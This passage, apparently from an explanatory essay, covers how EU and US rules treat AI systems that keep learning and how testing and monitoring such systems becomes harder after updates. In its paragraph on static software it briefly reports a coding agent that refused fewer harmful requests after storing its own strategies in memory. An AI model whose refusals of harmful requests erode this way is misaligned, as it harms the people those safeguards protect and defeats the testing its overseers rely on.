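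The European Union's AI Act, whose definitions have applied since February 2025, covers systems that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". Because of the word "may", the Commission's non-binding guidelines treat adaptiveness as optional, so a frozen model can count too. Learning matters more in the Act's rules for high-risk systems, most of which do not yet apply. Providers will have to guard against feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs become its later inputs. A substantial modification will require a new assessment, but changes that the provider specified and documented at the first assessment will not count as substantial.

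The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, while older products stay under the 1985 rules. Courts deciding whether a product is defective must consider the effect of its ability to keep learning. Claimants do not have to prove fault, so a company cannot avoid liability just by showing that it did not predict what its product would do. It may have a defence if the state of scientific knowledge made the defect impossible to discover, although member states can restrict this. The directive covers injury and property damage but not purely financial loss, so the child injured by the robot dog could have a claim, but the executive who missed his meeting could not.

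In the United States, Congress authorised predetermined change control plans for medical devices in 2022, and the Food and Drug Administration issued final guidance for devices that use AI in December 2024. In such a plan, a manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will develop and test them, and their risks. If the agency approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application each time. For example, it could retrain a program that reads scans to work with a new scanner, but could not turn it into a test for a different disease. The manufacturer has to set the limits of a change in advance, but need not predict every output.

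### What change does to earlier tests

Testing can't cover every possible input, even when a system stays the same. Hilbert cites an estimate that GPT-4 could receive about 10^640,000 different full-length prompts, so testers rely on samples. If a frozen system passes 3,000 randomly chosen cases, they can be about 95% confident that it fails less than once in a thousand, provided later cases resemble the tested ones.

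This result applies only to the version they tested. After an update, they need some way to relate the new version to the old one. If they run both on the same kinds of cases and find that the outputs differ at most 2% of the time, the new version's failure rate can be no higher than 0.1% plus 2%, or 2.1%, since every changed output might be a failure. This limit is still useful, but it is 21 times as high as the old one. Testing the new version from scratch would give a better figure, but that figure would apply only until the next update.

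Makers of static software also have to test their updates, but they know when each update happens and can send the same version to everyone. If C goes to 10,000 houses, there may soon be 10,000 slightly different versions, none of which the factory has tested. Freezing the weights does not prevent this if the system keeps a memory. The coding agent, for example, refused fewer harmful requests after storing its own strategies.

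Regular checks help, but a small one can easily miss a decline. If a system's failure rate has risen from 0.1% to 1%, a weekly check of 100 cases has about a 37% chance of finding no failures. By the time a later check finds one, the system may have been doing harm for weeks. Wiener worried about this kind of delay. Restoring an earlier version can stop further harm, but it also removes anything useful the system has learned since.

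Makers can also test how a system learns. C's maker could run it through thousands of simulated winters, with weak boilers, draughty walls and owners who light stoves, and check what it does after each. This gives some evidence about versions of C that do not exist yet, but only for houses like the simulated ones. Microsoft's tests of Tay had the same weakness. The rule that turns on the boiler at 5°C is easier to rely on, because nothing C learns can alter it. If the maker also let Controller D, which can rewrite parts of its own model, rewrite that rule, somebody would have to retest it after every change.
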